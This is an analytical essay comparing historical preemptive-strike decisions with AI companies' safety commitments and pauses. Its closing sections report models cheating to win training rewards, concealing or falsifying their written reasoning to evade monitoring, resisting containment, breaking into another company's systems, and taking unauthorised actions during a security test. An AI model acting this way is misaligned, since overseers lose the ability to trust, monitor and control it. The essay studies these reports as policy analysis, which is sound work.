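In mid-May 1967 Egypt put its forces on alert after the Soviet Union falsely warned it that Israel was preparing to attack Syria. Egypt then asked the United Nations to withdraw the troops that had stood between the Egyptian and Israeli armies for ten years. On 22 May President Gamal Abdel Nasser closed the Gulf of Aqaba to Israeli ships, a step Israel had long said it would treat as a declaration of war. Over the next two weeks Egypt gathered more than 1,000 tanks in the Sinai desert.

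Everyone could see Nasser's tanks in May 1967, but it was much less clear whether he meant to use them. Abba Eban, the Israeli foreign minister, arrived in Washington on 25 May with an assessment that an attack was imminent. According to the State Department's summary of the American records, the officials he met all replied that their own intelligence did not indicate one. Secretary of State Dean Rusk (1967) added in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson* that Eban himself did not intend to press the point. Israel's closest friend did not believe the warning behind a war that people often treat as the model of a preemptive strike.

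Israel could strike, or it could wait for an American and British plan to reopen the gulf, perhaps with an international naval force. President Lyndon Johnson twice told Eban, "Israel will not be alone unless it decides to go it alone." The Israeli cabinet agreed to wait, largely because of Eban's report of these conversations. On 3 June Johnson repeated the message in his *Letter From President Johnson to Prime Minister Eshkol* (1967). But the United States was also waiting for other countries. Johnson wrote that American leaders were unanimous that it should not "move in isolation", and that other maritime powers might not join a naval force until the United Nations had finished its work.

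Shortly before the Six Day War, Israel's generals confronted the prime minister, Levi Eshkol, about the danger of waiting, according to Ginsburg's *Revealed, the war before the Six Day War*. Yitzhak Rabin, the chief of staff, said that every day's delay made it more likely that Jordan, Iraq and Syria would join in. Ariel Sharon accused the government of running around among the great powers asking to be saved. Eshkol asked for a few more days. He said that the army had got all its equipment through those appeals, and that even if Israel won, it would need an ally willing to help it rearm.

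The cabinet authorised military action on 4 June, and the next morning Israeli aircraft destroyed much of the Egyptian air force on the ground.

Eshkol's fear of losing American support delayed the strike but did not prevent it. What changed in those last days is still in dispute. The editor of the State Department's records found no evidence that Johnson gave Israel permission, but thought the Israelis may well have concluded that he would not be too upset. The head of Israeli military intelligence had told ministers that the president would be annoyed and the world would condemn Israel, but that the United States would not be a major obstacle. He was roughly right. Washington cut off arms shipments to both sides during the fighting, but unlike President Eisenhower after an earlier war, Johnson did not press Israel to give up the land it had captured.

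### The morning of 6 October 1973

Israel had many signs that war was coming in 1973 but misread most of them. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* explains that its intelligence services assumed Egypt would not attack until it had long-range aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter Israeli raids deep into Egypt. Egypt had also held an exercise near the Suez Canal every year so that another build-up there would look routine. According to the Defense Department's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, three American agencies had also assured Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, that no massive attack was coming.

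At 3:50 in the morning on 6 October, the holy day of Yom Kippur, Meir's military secretary woke her with a message from Zvi Zamir, the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad. Zamir had gone to London to meet Ashraf Marwan, the Egyptian source. The full report followed a few hours later. According to the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, it said that Egypt would bombard Israeli positions, cross the canal and seize a strip about 10 kilometres wide, while Syria attacked the Golan Heights. Marwan put the chance that the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, would change his mind at 1 percent.

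Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, did not believe the warning and kept saying that Sadat knew he would lose and might still back down. According to the Irish Times' *Israeli leadership in disarray before Yom Kippur war*, the leadership as a whole was not convinced. Kipnis (2023) argues instead that the war did not surprise Israel's leaders at all and that their political conduct beforehand matters more than any intelligence failure.

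Kipnis seems closer to the truth, at least about that morning. Meir's first words on the telephone were that she had known this would happen, and within hours she had ordered a large call-up of reserves. She still had some doubt, because she said "if there really is a war" when she explained the call-up. But she and her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, argued against striking first almost entirely because of how other countries would react. Dayan ruled out a strike even "five minutes beforehand", when nobody could have doubted that an attack was coming.

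At a meeting that began at 8:05, David Elazar, the chief of staff, wanted to destroy the Syrian air force at around noon and then attack Syria's anti-aircraft missiles. He said this would give Israel a huge advantage and save many lives. He also wanted to mobilise about 200,000 reservists. Dayan proposed 50,000 to 60,000, because he thought even a full call-up before any shooting would make Israel look like the aggressor. Elazar replied that people would blame Israel anyway, so he would rather they said Israel had started the war and won, according to minutes quoted in Ynetnews' *Morning of Yom Kippur War*.

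Meir agreed with Elazar about mobilising and with Dayan against the strike. She formally postponed the decision on the strike, but in practice she had already rejected it. She said a strike was very tempting, "but this is not 1967", and other countries would not believe that Israel had acted in self-defence. She expected to need American weapons and diplomatic support within days. Kissinger had advised two successive Israeli ambassadors that Israel should never let itself be accused of starting a war.

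Tsoref, in *Golda Meir's Leadership in the Yom Kippur War*, points out that Meir was foreign minister when Israel had to withdraw from Sinai after the 1956 war, and had learned what could happen when Israel fought without American consent. Ministers thought the world had tolerated Israel's first strike in 1967 because the country was small and openly threatened. By 1973 Israel held large areas of captured land between its enemies and its cities, so ministers expected less sympathy if it struck first again.

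The order of events that day helps show what the United States contributed.

| Time in Israel | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:50 | Meir learns of the warning |
| 08:05 | A meeting begins at which she in effect decides against a strike |
| 10:15 | She promises the American ambassador that Israel will not strike first |
| Shortly after 12:00 | Kissinger, woken in New York, tells an Israeli diplomat that there must be no preemptive strike |
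| About 14:00 | Egypt and Syria attack, roughly four hours earlier than ministers had expected |

American officials soon wanted to play down their part. Three days later William Quandt (1973), in *Talking Points for Meeting with Bipartisan Leadership of Congress*, drafted the line "We did not stop Israel from acting" for Kissinger to use. But on the morning of the attack, Kissinger (1973), in *Report to the President*, had told President Richard Nixon that he had warned Israel against any preemptive attack. Quandt's line is true in a narrow sense, because Meir had made her promise before Kissinger's call. But she made it because she already knew what he would say, so American opinion had mattered a good deal even without a veto.

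In the decision rule's terms, p was close to 1 and Israel still did not strike, as we would expect if the consequences of acting hold actors back. Elazar suggested using the four hours before a strike to talk to the Americans, who might themselves conclude that an Arab attack was certain and stop objecting. In effect, he hoped that sharing the evidence would lower K. Meir shared the warning, but she promised restraint in the same conversation, so she never found out whether the Americans would have dropped their objection.

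The next day, Syrian units came close to the bridges over the Jordan, and Egyptian troops surrounded many of the Israeli outposts along the canal. Meir said that if Israel were ever in such a situation again, "we have to ignore the world and let the army start". Tsoref describes this as the only time in the war that she expressed remorse for refusing the strike.

Her regret shows a weakness in using this case as a test. On the morning of 6 October she had told the American ambassador that she was confident of victory. If Israel was going to win anyway, a first strike would save lives but would not decide whether the country survived, so she had less reason to risk American anger. Once she thought defeat was possible, she gave the world's opinion much less weight. Her decision therefore depended on underestimating the danger as well as on the political risk of acting.

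It is also unclear what Israel gained from her restraint. Deputy Prime Minister Yigal Allon reminded Kissinger that night that Israel had held back "for political reasons which he is aware of". But the American government was slow to send weapons in the first week, and its airlift began only on 13 October, the day covered by Israel State Archives' *Saturday, 13 October*. It might have sent fewer weapons, or sent them later, if Israel had fired first. Nor is it clear how much Elazar's strike would have achieved. He was preparing for the enemy to attack at about five in the afternoon, and the strike he described that morning was aimed at Syria and would not have stopped the Egyptians at the canal.

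Israel had planned to call up its reserves at least two days before a war, so it was unprepared on 6 October 1973 mainly because its leaders had not believed the warnings. Their worry about the political consequences of acting explains only what they did in the last ten hours before the attack, though it may explain more if Kipnis is right about what they knew earlier.

### The United States and China's nuclear programme, 1961 to 1964

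American leaders had years to decide what to do about China's nuclear programme, but much poorer evidence. The main history is William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). When John F. Kennedy became president in 1961, intelligence analysts knew that the programme existed but described their evidence as fragmentary. Spy planes and satellites later found several important sites, but the analysts still wrongly assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium. The Chinese were in fact enriching uranium at a plant in Lanzhou that the Americans thought was unfinished.

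Analysts were confident that China would eventually have a bomb, but they were unsure when. In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a test tower at Lop Nur, in western China. The analysts still concluded that a test was unlikely before the end of the year, because they did not think China had enough plutonium. On 15 October, the day before China tested its bomb, they changed their minds and said that a test could happen at any time, most likely within six to eight months.

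The prospect of a Chinese nuclear test alarmed Kennedy from the start. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought it would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. He raised the problem with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in 1961, without success. By one official's account, he wondered aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese sites. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later dismissed such remarks as just talk, but Burr and Richelson show that officials drew up contingency plans for air attacks and discussed a commando raid with the government of Taiwan.

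The careful analysis came only after Kennedy's death. In *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action* (April 1964), the State Department planner Robert Johnson examined open attack, attack in response to Chinese aggression, and covert action. He thought covert action the most politically feasible. But he expected any attack to put the known nuclear sites out of operation for four or five years at most, and he could not be sure that the Americans had found them all. China might retaliate against Taiwan. Governments that China did not threaten would ask why the United States had bombed a country for doing what four others had already done. Johnson had concluded in an earlier study that China would behave cautiously once it had the bomb, so he did not think the danger justified great political damage.

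On 15 September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let the Chinese test happen than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They would consider attacking the sites if war with China broke out for other reasons, and they wanted to ask the Soviet Union once more about acting together. Johnson approved their recommendations the same day. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador told Bundy, in effect, that his government took a Chinese bomb for granted.

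McCone (1964), in *Memorandum for the Record*, gives a striking account of that meeting. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, wanted to send a spy plane over the test site to find out when the test would be. Rusk, who was still secretary of state, objected that he would not do anything differently if he knew. McCone could not believe this, and listed people they could tell: the Soviets, the allies in Europe and Asia, the press. Rusk still thought that the embarrassment of losing a plane outweighed the benefit. Better evidence has no value to someone who has already ruled out everything it could lead to. (The president did approve a flight later that day, by a less risky plan.)

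Some officials disagreed with the decision, or had not heard about it. At a planning lunch two days later, Henry Rowen of the Defense Department argued for a limited air attack on two key sites, according to notes published with McCone's memorandum. He thought it would gain two to five years. Others asked whether the precedent would encourage Egypt to attack Israel's nuclear facilities, and whether the United States could repeat the attack every time China rebuilt.

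Fear of the political consequences seems to have held those leaders back too, but unlike Meir, they had also decided that the danger was fairly small. The two judgements may have influenced each other, since an official who expects an attack to be politically disastrous has good reason to welcome a study that found it unnecessary. Rowen complained that many of his colleagues took an "excessively cheery" view, but they turned out to be right. China did not attack its neighbours with its new weapons, and Burr and Richelson think that bombing China would undoubtedly have done more harm than good.

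### Cuba in 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and Kennedy learned of them two days later. His analysts were certain that these were missile sites, but they did not know exactly when the missiles would be ready and had not found any nuclear warheads.

Kennedy's advisers discussed diplomacy, a naval blockade, an air strike on the missiles, a much larger air attack and an invasion. On the first day, Kennedy and most of the others leaned towards a strike. But his brother Robert compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor, and several advisers expected the Soviet Union to respond against West Berlin or against American missiles in Turkey. The general who would have commanded the strike then admitted that he could not promise to destroy every missile.

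Kennedy chose the blockade, calling it a "quarantine" because a blockade is traditionally an act of war. On 23 October the Organization of American States backed it without a dissenting vote. This gave his lawyers a better legal argument than self-defence, which they worried other countries could use to justify their own strikes. The vote also made it harder for Khrushchev to present the crisis as a quarrel between the United States and a small neighbour.

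The blockade could not remove missiles that were already in Cuba, so Kennedy kept the air strike ready as a threat. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to take them away. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Kennedy was as sure of his evidence as Meir was of hers, and like her he worried about striking first. He had an alternative that put pressure on the Soviet Union without killing anyone, and days to arrange support for it. Fear of the Soviet response probably influenced him at least as much as concern for reputation. That fear was better founded than he knew. Thirty years later, Russian officials revealed that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against the invasion that American planners expected to follow an air strike.

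### The Syrian reactor in 2007

In the spring of 2007 Israeli officials showed the American government photographs of a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert. The photographs, taken inside and outside the building, showed a nearly finished nuclear reactor of a North Korean design. American analysts had high confidence that it was a reactor but only low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium and no sign of work on a warhead.

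Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb Syria's reactor. Vice President Dick Cheney supported the idea, but most of Bush's other senior advisers opposed it. The alternative was to expose the reactor publicly and demand that Syria dismantle it, with force as a last resort. The mistaken invasion of Iraq had taken place only four years earlier. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he told Olmert he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said it had a weapons programme.

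Olmert replied that he found this very disturbing. He did not ask for permission to act alone, and Bush did not try to stop him. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on the night of 5 September, before it had started operating. Once it was running, bombing it could have spread radioactive material.

Israel then said nothing about the attack, because its officials thought that President Bashar al-Assad would be less likely to retaliate if nobody humiliated him in public. He did not retaliate. Syria denied that there had been a reactor, and Israel did not officially admit to the attack until 2018.

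Israel and the United States looked at the same photographs and reached different decisions. Israel was Syria's neighbour and had more to lose from a Syrian bomb. The false alarm over Iraq had just done the United States great harm, and this seems to have raised the standard of proof that Bush required. He refused partly because of the political risk and partly because he doubted the evidence, which he might have accepted if not for Iraq.

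### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran's nuclear programme was widely known by 2025. In May of that year the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short step from the level used in weapons. On 12 June the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Iran's intentions were much less certain. The American director of national intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a bomb, while the Israeli government said Iran had begun moving towards one.

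The United States and Israel had several alternatives to an attack. They could use sanctions, and they had years of experience with sabotage. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, is widely attributed to them. American and Iranian negotiators were also due to meet again on 15 June, and President Donald Trump had publicly asked Israel not to attack while the talks continued. American officials also worried about Iranian missiles hitting their bases in the region. But Iran was weaker than it had been, because Israel had damaged its air defences the previous October and had badly hurt Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally.

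Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. The United States at first said it was not involved. On 22 June it bombed three nuclear sites, including Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, which Israel had no bombs heavy enough to destroy. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities and, after giving notice, at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire followed within two days.

The reaction abroad was mild, as President Macron's comments showed, and this plausibly made the next attack easier to order. The United States and Israel attacked again in 2026, but too little is public about that decision to say how leaders weighed their agencies' warnings of the risks to the region.

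The second attack is also consistent with Robert Johnson's 1964 concern that if China rebuilt its facilities, the United States would have to decide whether to bomb them again under less favourable circumstances. A strike that only delays a rival's weapons programme may commit a government to more strikes.

### What separated action from inaction

| Case | Confidence in the warning | More limited option | Patron or partner | Retaliation feared | Decision |
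|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1967 | High in Israel, low in Washington | An international naval force that never came together | The United States objected, then seemed to soften | Soviet involvement, which generals thought unlikely | Struck after waiting two weeks |
| Israel, 1973 | High, with one senior doubter | Calling up reserves | The United States was expected to object | Little extra, since an attack was coming anyway | Called up reserves, did not strike |
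| United States and China, 1964 | High that a bomb was coming, low that it would be very dangerous | Covert action of doubtful value | The Soviet Union would not join | Against Taiwan or American bases | Let the test happen |
| United States and Cuba, 1962 | Very high | Blockade | Regional backing | Against Berlin, or nuclear war | Blockaded |
| United States and Syria, 2007 | High for the reactor, low for a weapon | Public exposure and diplomacy | Israel wanted a strike | A wider regional war | Declined to strike |
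| Israel and Syria, 2007 | High | One night's bombing, kept quiet | The United States did not object | Modest if Assad could save face | Struck |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 | High for the uranium, disputed for intentions | Talks, sanctions, sabotage | The United States tolerated Israel's attack, then joined | Real, but less than before | Struck |

Confidence in the warning is a poor guide to which of these leaders attacked. Meir did not strike, although her warning gave the time of the attack to within hours, whereas Israel struck in 1967 on an assessment that American analysts rejected. In 2025 two countries attacked Iran even though the main intelligence service of one of them had said that Iran was not building a bomb. Confidence did matter to Bush in 2007, but mainly because the last war had made being wrong so damaging.

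A patron's expected reaction fits the Israeli cases better. Israel struck three times when it thought the United States would tolerate an attack and held back once when it thought otherwise. Comparing 1967 with 1973 is especially useful because the country, its main enemies and several of its leaders were the same. But Israel was also far more confident in 1973 that it could survive being attacked first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the American attitude.

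That explanation does not fit the United States, which had no patron to please. Fear of retaliation and doubts about whether an attack would end the threat seem to have mattered most there. Kennedy expected a strike on Cuba to risk nuclear war and miss some of the missiles. Johnson's advisers expected an attack on China to delay its nuclear program by only a few years. By June 2025, American leaders thought Iran could do much less harm in return, and they had a bomb designed for the most difficult target.

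Having a limited option did not always make a first strike less likely. In Cuba the blockade replaced an air strike, but in Syria the limited option was itself a strike, small and quiet enough that Israel could carry it out without starting a war. Both cases suggest that leaders who believe a warning seldom do nothing, and that they look for the step with the fewest drawbacks that might work. Even Meir mobilised an army, though she risked being called the aggressor.

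Moving first therefore had real political drawbacks, which leaders discussed in private as well as in public. These drawbacks delayed one strike and led leaders to replace another with a blockade. The 1973 case is the only one in which they look like the main reason a leader who believed a warning refused to strike, and her confidence in victory also played a part.

### What six cases cannot show

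These are famous cases, chosen because good documents or histories exist and because the leaders did different things. They can show that leaders had a reason to wait and that it was sometimes decisive, but they can't show how often it is. A warning that an official quietly set aside would rarely leave enough records for a historian to find.

In every case, the actor was Israel or the United States, much as in RAND's twelve cases. The Soviet Union threatened action against China's nuclear sites in 1969, during border fighting, but did not follow through, and its reasons might be quite different from theirs.

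Leaders' own explanations also call for some caution. Bush wrote his account after he knew the outcome. Minutes from the time are better evidence, but ministers know that someone is taking notes, and they may say they hesitated over American support because that sounds more respectable than fear. Meir's reasons are unusually convincing because she gave similar ones to her closest advisers, her full cabinet and the American ambassador within a few hours.

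### Where the likeness to AI fails

Syria's reactor at al-Kibar was a single building in a desert. It took years to build and had no obvious civilian purpose, and Israel's strike left Syria without a reactor. Much of what made that strike possible would be missing with AI. A large data centre is easy to see, but it may serve hospitals and banks as well as a military project. The developers may spread their work over several sites. They can also keep copies of a finished model's files elsewhere, so bombing the computers would interrupt the project without destroying the model.

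China's nuclear programme is a better comparison, and it suggests that a successful attack would be difficult. American analysts had satellites, spy planes and several years, but they were wrong about the bomb's fuel. Robert Johnson noted that a lasting effect would require destroying China's research facilities, and probably killing or removing its scientists and engineers. He thought that photographs could never identify the laboratories, because such buildings need not have any distinguishing features. An AI project similarly depends on skilled people and ordinary-looking buildings, and its results are easier to copy than a bomb.

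Deciding what counts as a threat is also harder, as Wildeford and Delaney argue. Officials who were warned about the foreign laboratory would be in a position most like that of Kennedy's and Johnson's advisers, who had to judge what a rival would do with a capability it did not yet have.

The balance of power also differs. Cuba is the only one of the six cases in which two countries with large nuclear arsenals confronted each other, and the president chose the option that left the most room to retreat. Israel struck countries that could not destroy it, and its decisions depended heavily on a patron, which neither the United States nor China has. An American government deciding about a Chinese AI project could disregard an ally's objections more easily than Meir could, but it would have much more to fear from China.

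Unlike these leaders, Larkfield built the thing it was warned about, so it can test its model directly and withhold it without needing spies, bombers or an ally's permission.

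## Whether AI companies stop when their own evidence shows danger

Larkfield can easily test and withhold its own model, but the people who judge the test may be tempted to dismiss a result that would cost them money. Some AI companies have tried to limit that temptation by deciding in advance which results would make them stop.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise made in advance to take a stated step if a stated dangerous capability appears. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, gives the usual form. If a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay releasing or developing the model if necessary. Larkfield could have made such a promise a year before its tests:

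- Tripwire: the model can break into a power network's control systems with almost no human help.
- Test: the model attacks a realistic copy of a network while engineers watch.
- Response: Larkfield withholds the model until outside experts fail to get it to do this for them.

Karnofsky wanted tripwires only for severe dangers, such as those with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage. He also wanted them only where safeguards would be difficult, because a company can adopt an easy safeguard as soon as a risk looks plausible. His proposed tripwires included an AI's ability to help a non-expert make a biological weapon and its ability to automate AI research.

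Most tests in 2024 were far easier than the dangerous tasks they stood in for. Failing an easy test is good evidence that a model is harmless, but passing one is only weak evidence that it is dangerous. Karnofsky therefore proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could run in practice. In one example, the model guides an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. If it succeeds, no practical test remains that could show it is harmless, so the company should act as if the model may well be dangerous.

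A promise like this should make it easier to act. Larkfield's engineers would have had a year to prepare safeguards, and investors would have known why the company might withhold a model. Releasing it anyway would mean breaking a public promise. But Larkfield also decides which test results trigger the promise, runs the test, and can rewrite the promise.

### Anthropic's policy since 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, which meant pausing if the safeguards fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

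The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail and left the higher ones largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had expected some of the strongest safeguards to be beyond any single company, and had hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help.

Anthropic kept its promise at level 3. In May 2025 it turned on the safeguards for that level, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. When it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

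Anthropic has revised the policy repeatedly. These are some of the main changes:

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Anthropic tests every six months instead of every three, and replaces fixed tests with a general argument that a model is far from the threshold |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | It drops a promise to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time its models reach the current one |
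| 2.2 | May 2025 | It no longer requires level 3 security to stop any sophisticated insider, whether or not a state is behind the theft |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | It drops the promise to meet its full safety standard whatever competitors do |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | It states that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | It lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews of its risk reports |
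| 3.4 | July 2026 | It specifies that AI must speed up overall progress to cross the AI research threshold, not merely offset a slowdown |

Some of these changes improved the policy. Anthropic found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to test thoroughly, and version 3.2 gave outsiders more power. The timing of other changes is more concerning. Anthropic narrowed the level 3 security standard in the same month it began applying level 3 safeguards. It said the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a stolen copy was less likely to lead to this.

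Anthropic also released version 3.0 of its policy as its models were getting close to a threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its newest model had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. It replaced the previous version of the policy two weeks later.

### Why Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise

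Anthropic's most practical reason was that its tests often gave no clear answer. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such studies end. A company in that position can take precautions itself, but it has little evidence to persuade anyone else.

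Anthropic had also expected more help from governments, but American politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report's judgement that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause mainly because of what it expected competitors to do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded in the same passage that this situation "has not yet arisen".

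The current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Of the recommendations, Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix on competitors describes two situations in which it does promise to delay:

- Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
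- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can.

"Highly capable" here means roughly a model that could replace Anthropic's researchers, or AI that doubles the pace of progress. If a competitor only has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. In other cases it says only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

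In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay when the race is close and a competitor is careless, which is when a promise would matter most. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is close behind, so it could keep every promise in the appendix without ever stopping.

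Anthropic's reasoning is similar to that of a country in the RAND race model. When the shared danger is large, the country should go slowly only if it expects its rival to do the same. This makes sense for each company individually, but a company that demands strong evidence of its competitors' caution will usually carry on, and its competitors can then cite that as a reason to carry on too.

Critics worry that vague policies let a company justify whatever it already wanted to do. People who prefer flexibility reply that AI changes quickly, so a rigid promise made in 2023 could force a company to spend its effort on safeguards that no longer help. Both are partly right. The tests were ambiguous, and a company will struggle to keep a promise about a line if it cannot tell whether it has crossed it. However, Anthropic could have written clearer tests without making its caution depend on what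 competitors do.

Anthropic says it wants a "race to the top", in which its good practices put pressure on other companies to match them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that building ever stronger models to set an example also pushes others to build faster, and that the standard Anthropic is setting is still "woefully inadequate".

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind say about rivals

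Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to stay more protective than the rival.

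Google DeepMind took a looser position in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. It argued that some safeguards help society much less unless everyone adopts them, and said that its own adherence to the framework may depend on whether other companies adopt similar rules. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to announce a change of course.

OpenAI's version is the easiest for outsiders to check, because the company keeps its safeguards unless a rival does something specific, and then it has to say so. Anthropic's promises to delay, by contrast, apply only once it has good evidence about its competitors. But OpenAI's clause could still lower standards step by step. If a careless company released a dangerous model, OpenAI could lower its safeguards to slightly above that company's level, and a third company with a similar clause could then lower its own to slightly above OpenAI's.

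All three companies therefore have a written reason to carry on after a bad test result, if a competitor is careless enough.

### A threshold that did not require a stop

Anthropic's rewritten policy replaces the old threshold, which was whether a model could automate entry-level AI research. One way to meet the new threshold is for AI progress to reach twice the normal rate, meaning two years' worth of improvement in one year, if it is plausible that AI doing research caused much of the increase. Anthropic met it this way in November 2026. To illustrate the doubling, suppose companies normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At twice that rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

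In August, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then examined Anthropic's private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold.

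Anthropic said on 10 November, in a filing for its public share offering, that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement. He also compared successive versions of the filing. In the first, Anthropic warned that it might notice a large acceleration only after it had happened, and a week later it added that this had already happened once.

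Under Anthropic's 2023 approach, crossing a threshold without adequate safeguards would have meant a pause. The current policy instead calls for work that Anthropic can do while it continues developing AI, such as ambitious security research, recording and monitoring all critical AI development, and searching for hidden flaws in its models. The much harder standard, which includes a strong argument that even state-backed thieves could not misuse the models, is only a recommendation to the industry.

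Anthropic does take its softer goals seriously. One was to build an internal method for finding ways around its biological weapons filters that worked at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished in October, almost three months early. But the company graded its own work, and the goal never required it to hold back a product.

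### What employees told Axios

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, describes debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates spoke to Axios. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They also said that many employees no longer believed anyone could release the models safely.

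The sources blamed two developments. First, companies increasingly train models by trial and error, rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to win the reward. Second, the strongest models now show less of the written reasoning that researchers had relied on to catch bad behaviour, or write a misleading version of it.

Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. People also debated whether to keep the strongest models inside the companies and give outsiders access only through narrower products. Researchers who had worked directly on the question feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

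OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed one model's training to improve security.

The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to reporters than contented ones. Mills does not say what share of the staff agreed with the sources, but neither of the replies she quotes disputes the main claim. Amodei had written in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, and Anthropic's head of alignment research had repeated it. Anthropic's executives had received this warning and accepted at least part of it, so the case is a good test of whether a company will act on a danger it believes in.

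Anthropic has a strong objection to keeping models in-house. Doing so would stop criminals from using them, but it would not stop a model from misbehaving inside the company. Unreleased OpenAI models had already broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. The owner of an in-house model can also keep using it to build the next one. A company that withheld a model would lose sales but could keep its lead, so withholding it does not prove that the company has decided to slow down.

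### Pauses in training

Both companies had paused some training a few months earlier. OpenAI paused for two weeks in August after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic then revealed that it had paused for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government security test (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Fortune). The model had continued to treat its environment as a simulation after encountering evidence that it was connected to the real internet.

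These pauses show that companies can stop, at least briefly. But they came after the models had misbehaved, and within weeks of each other, so neither company fell far behind the other. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He also wanted more preventive controls, and "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions.

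Anthropic's next delay came closer to acting before an incident. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first large stage of building a model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wanted time to protect the model's files from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

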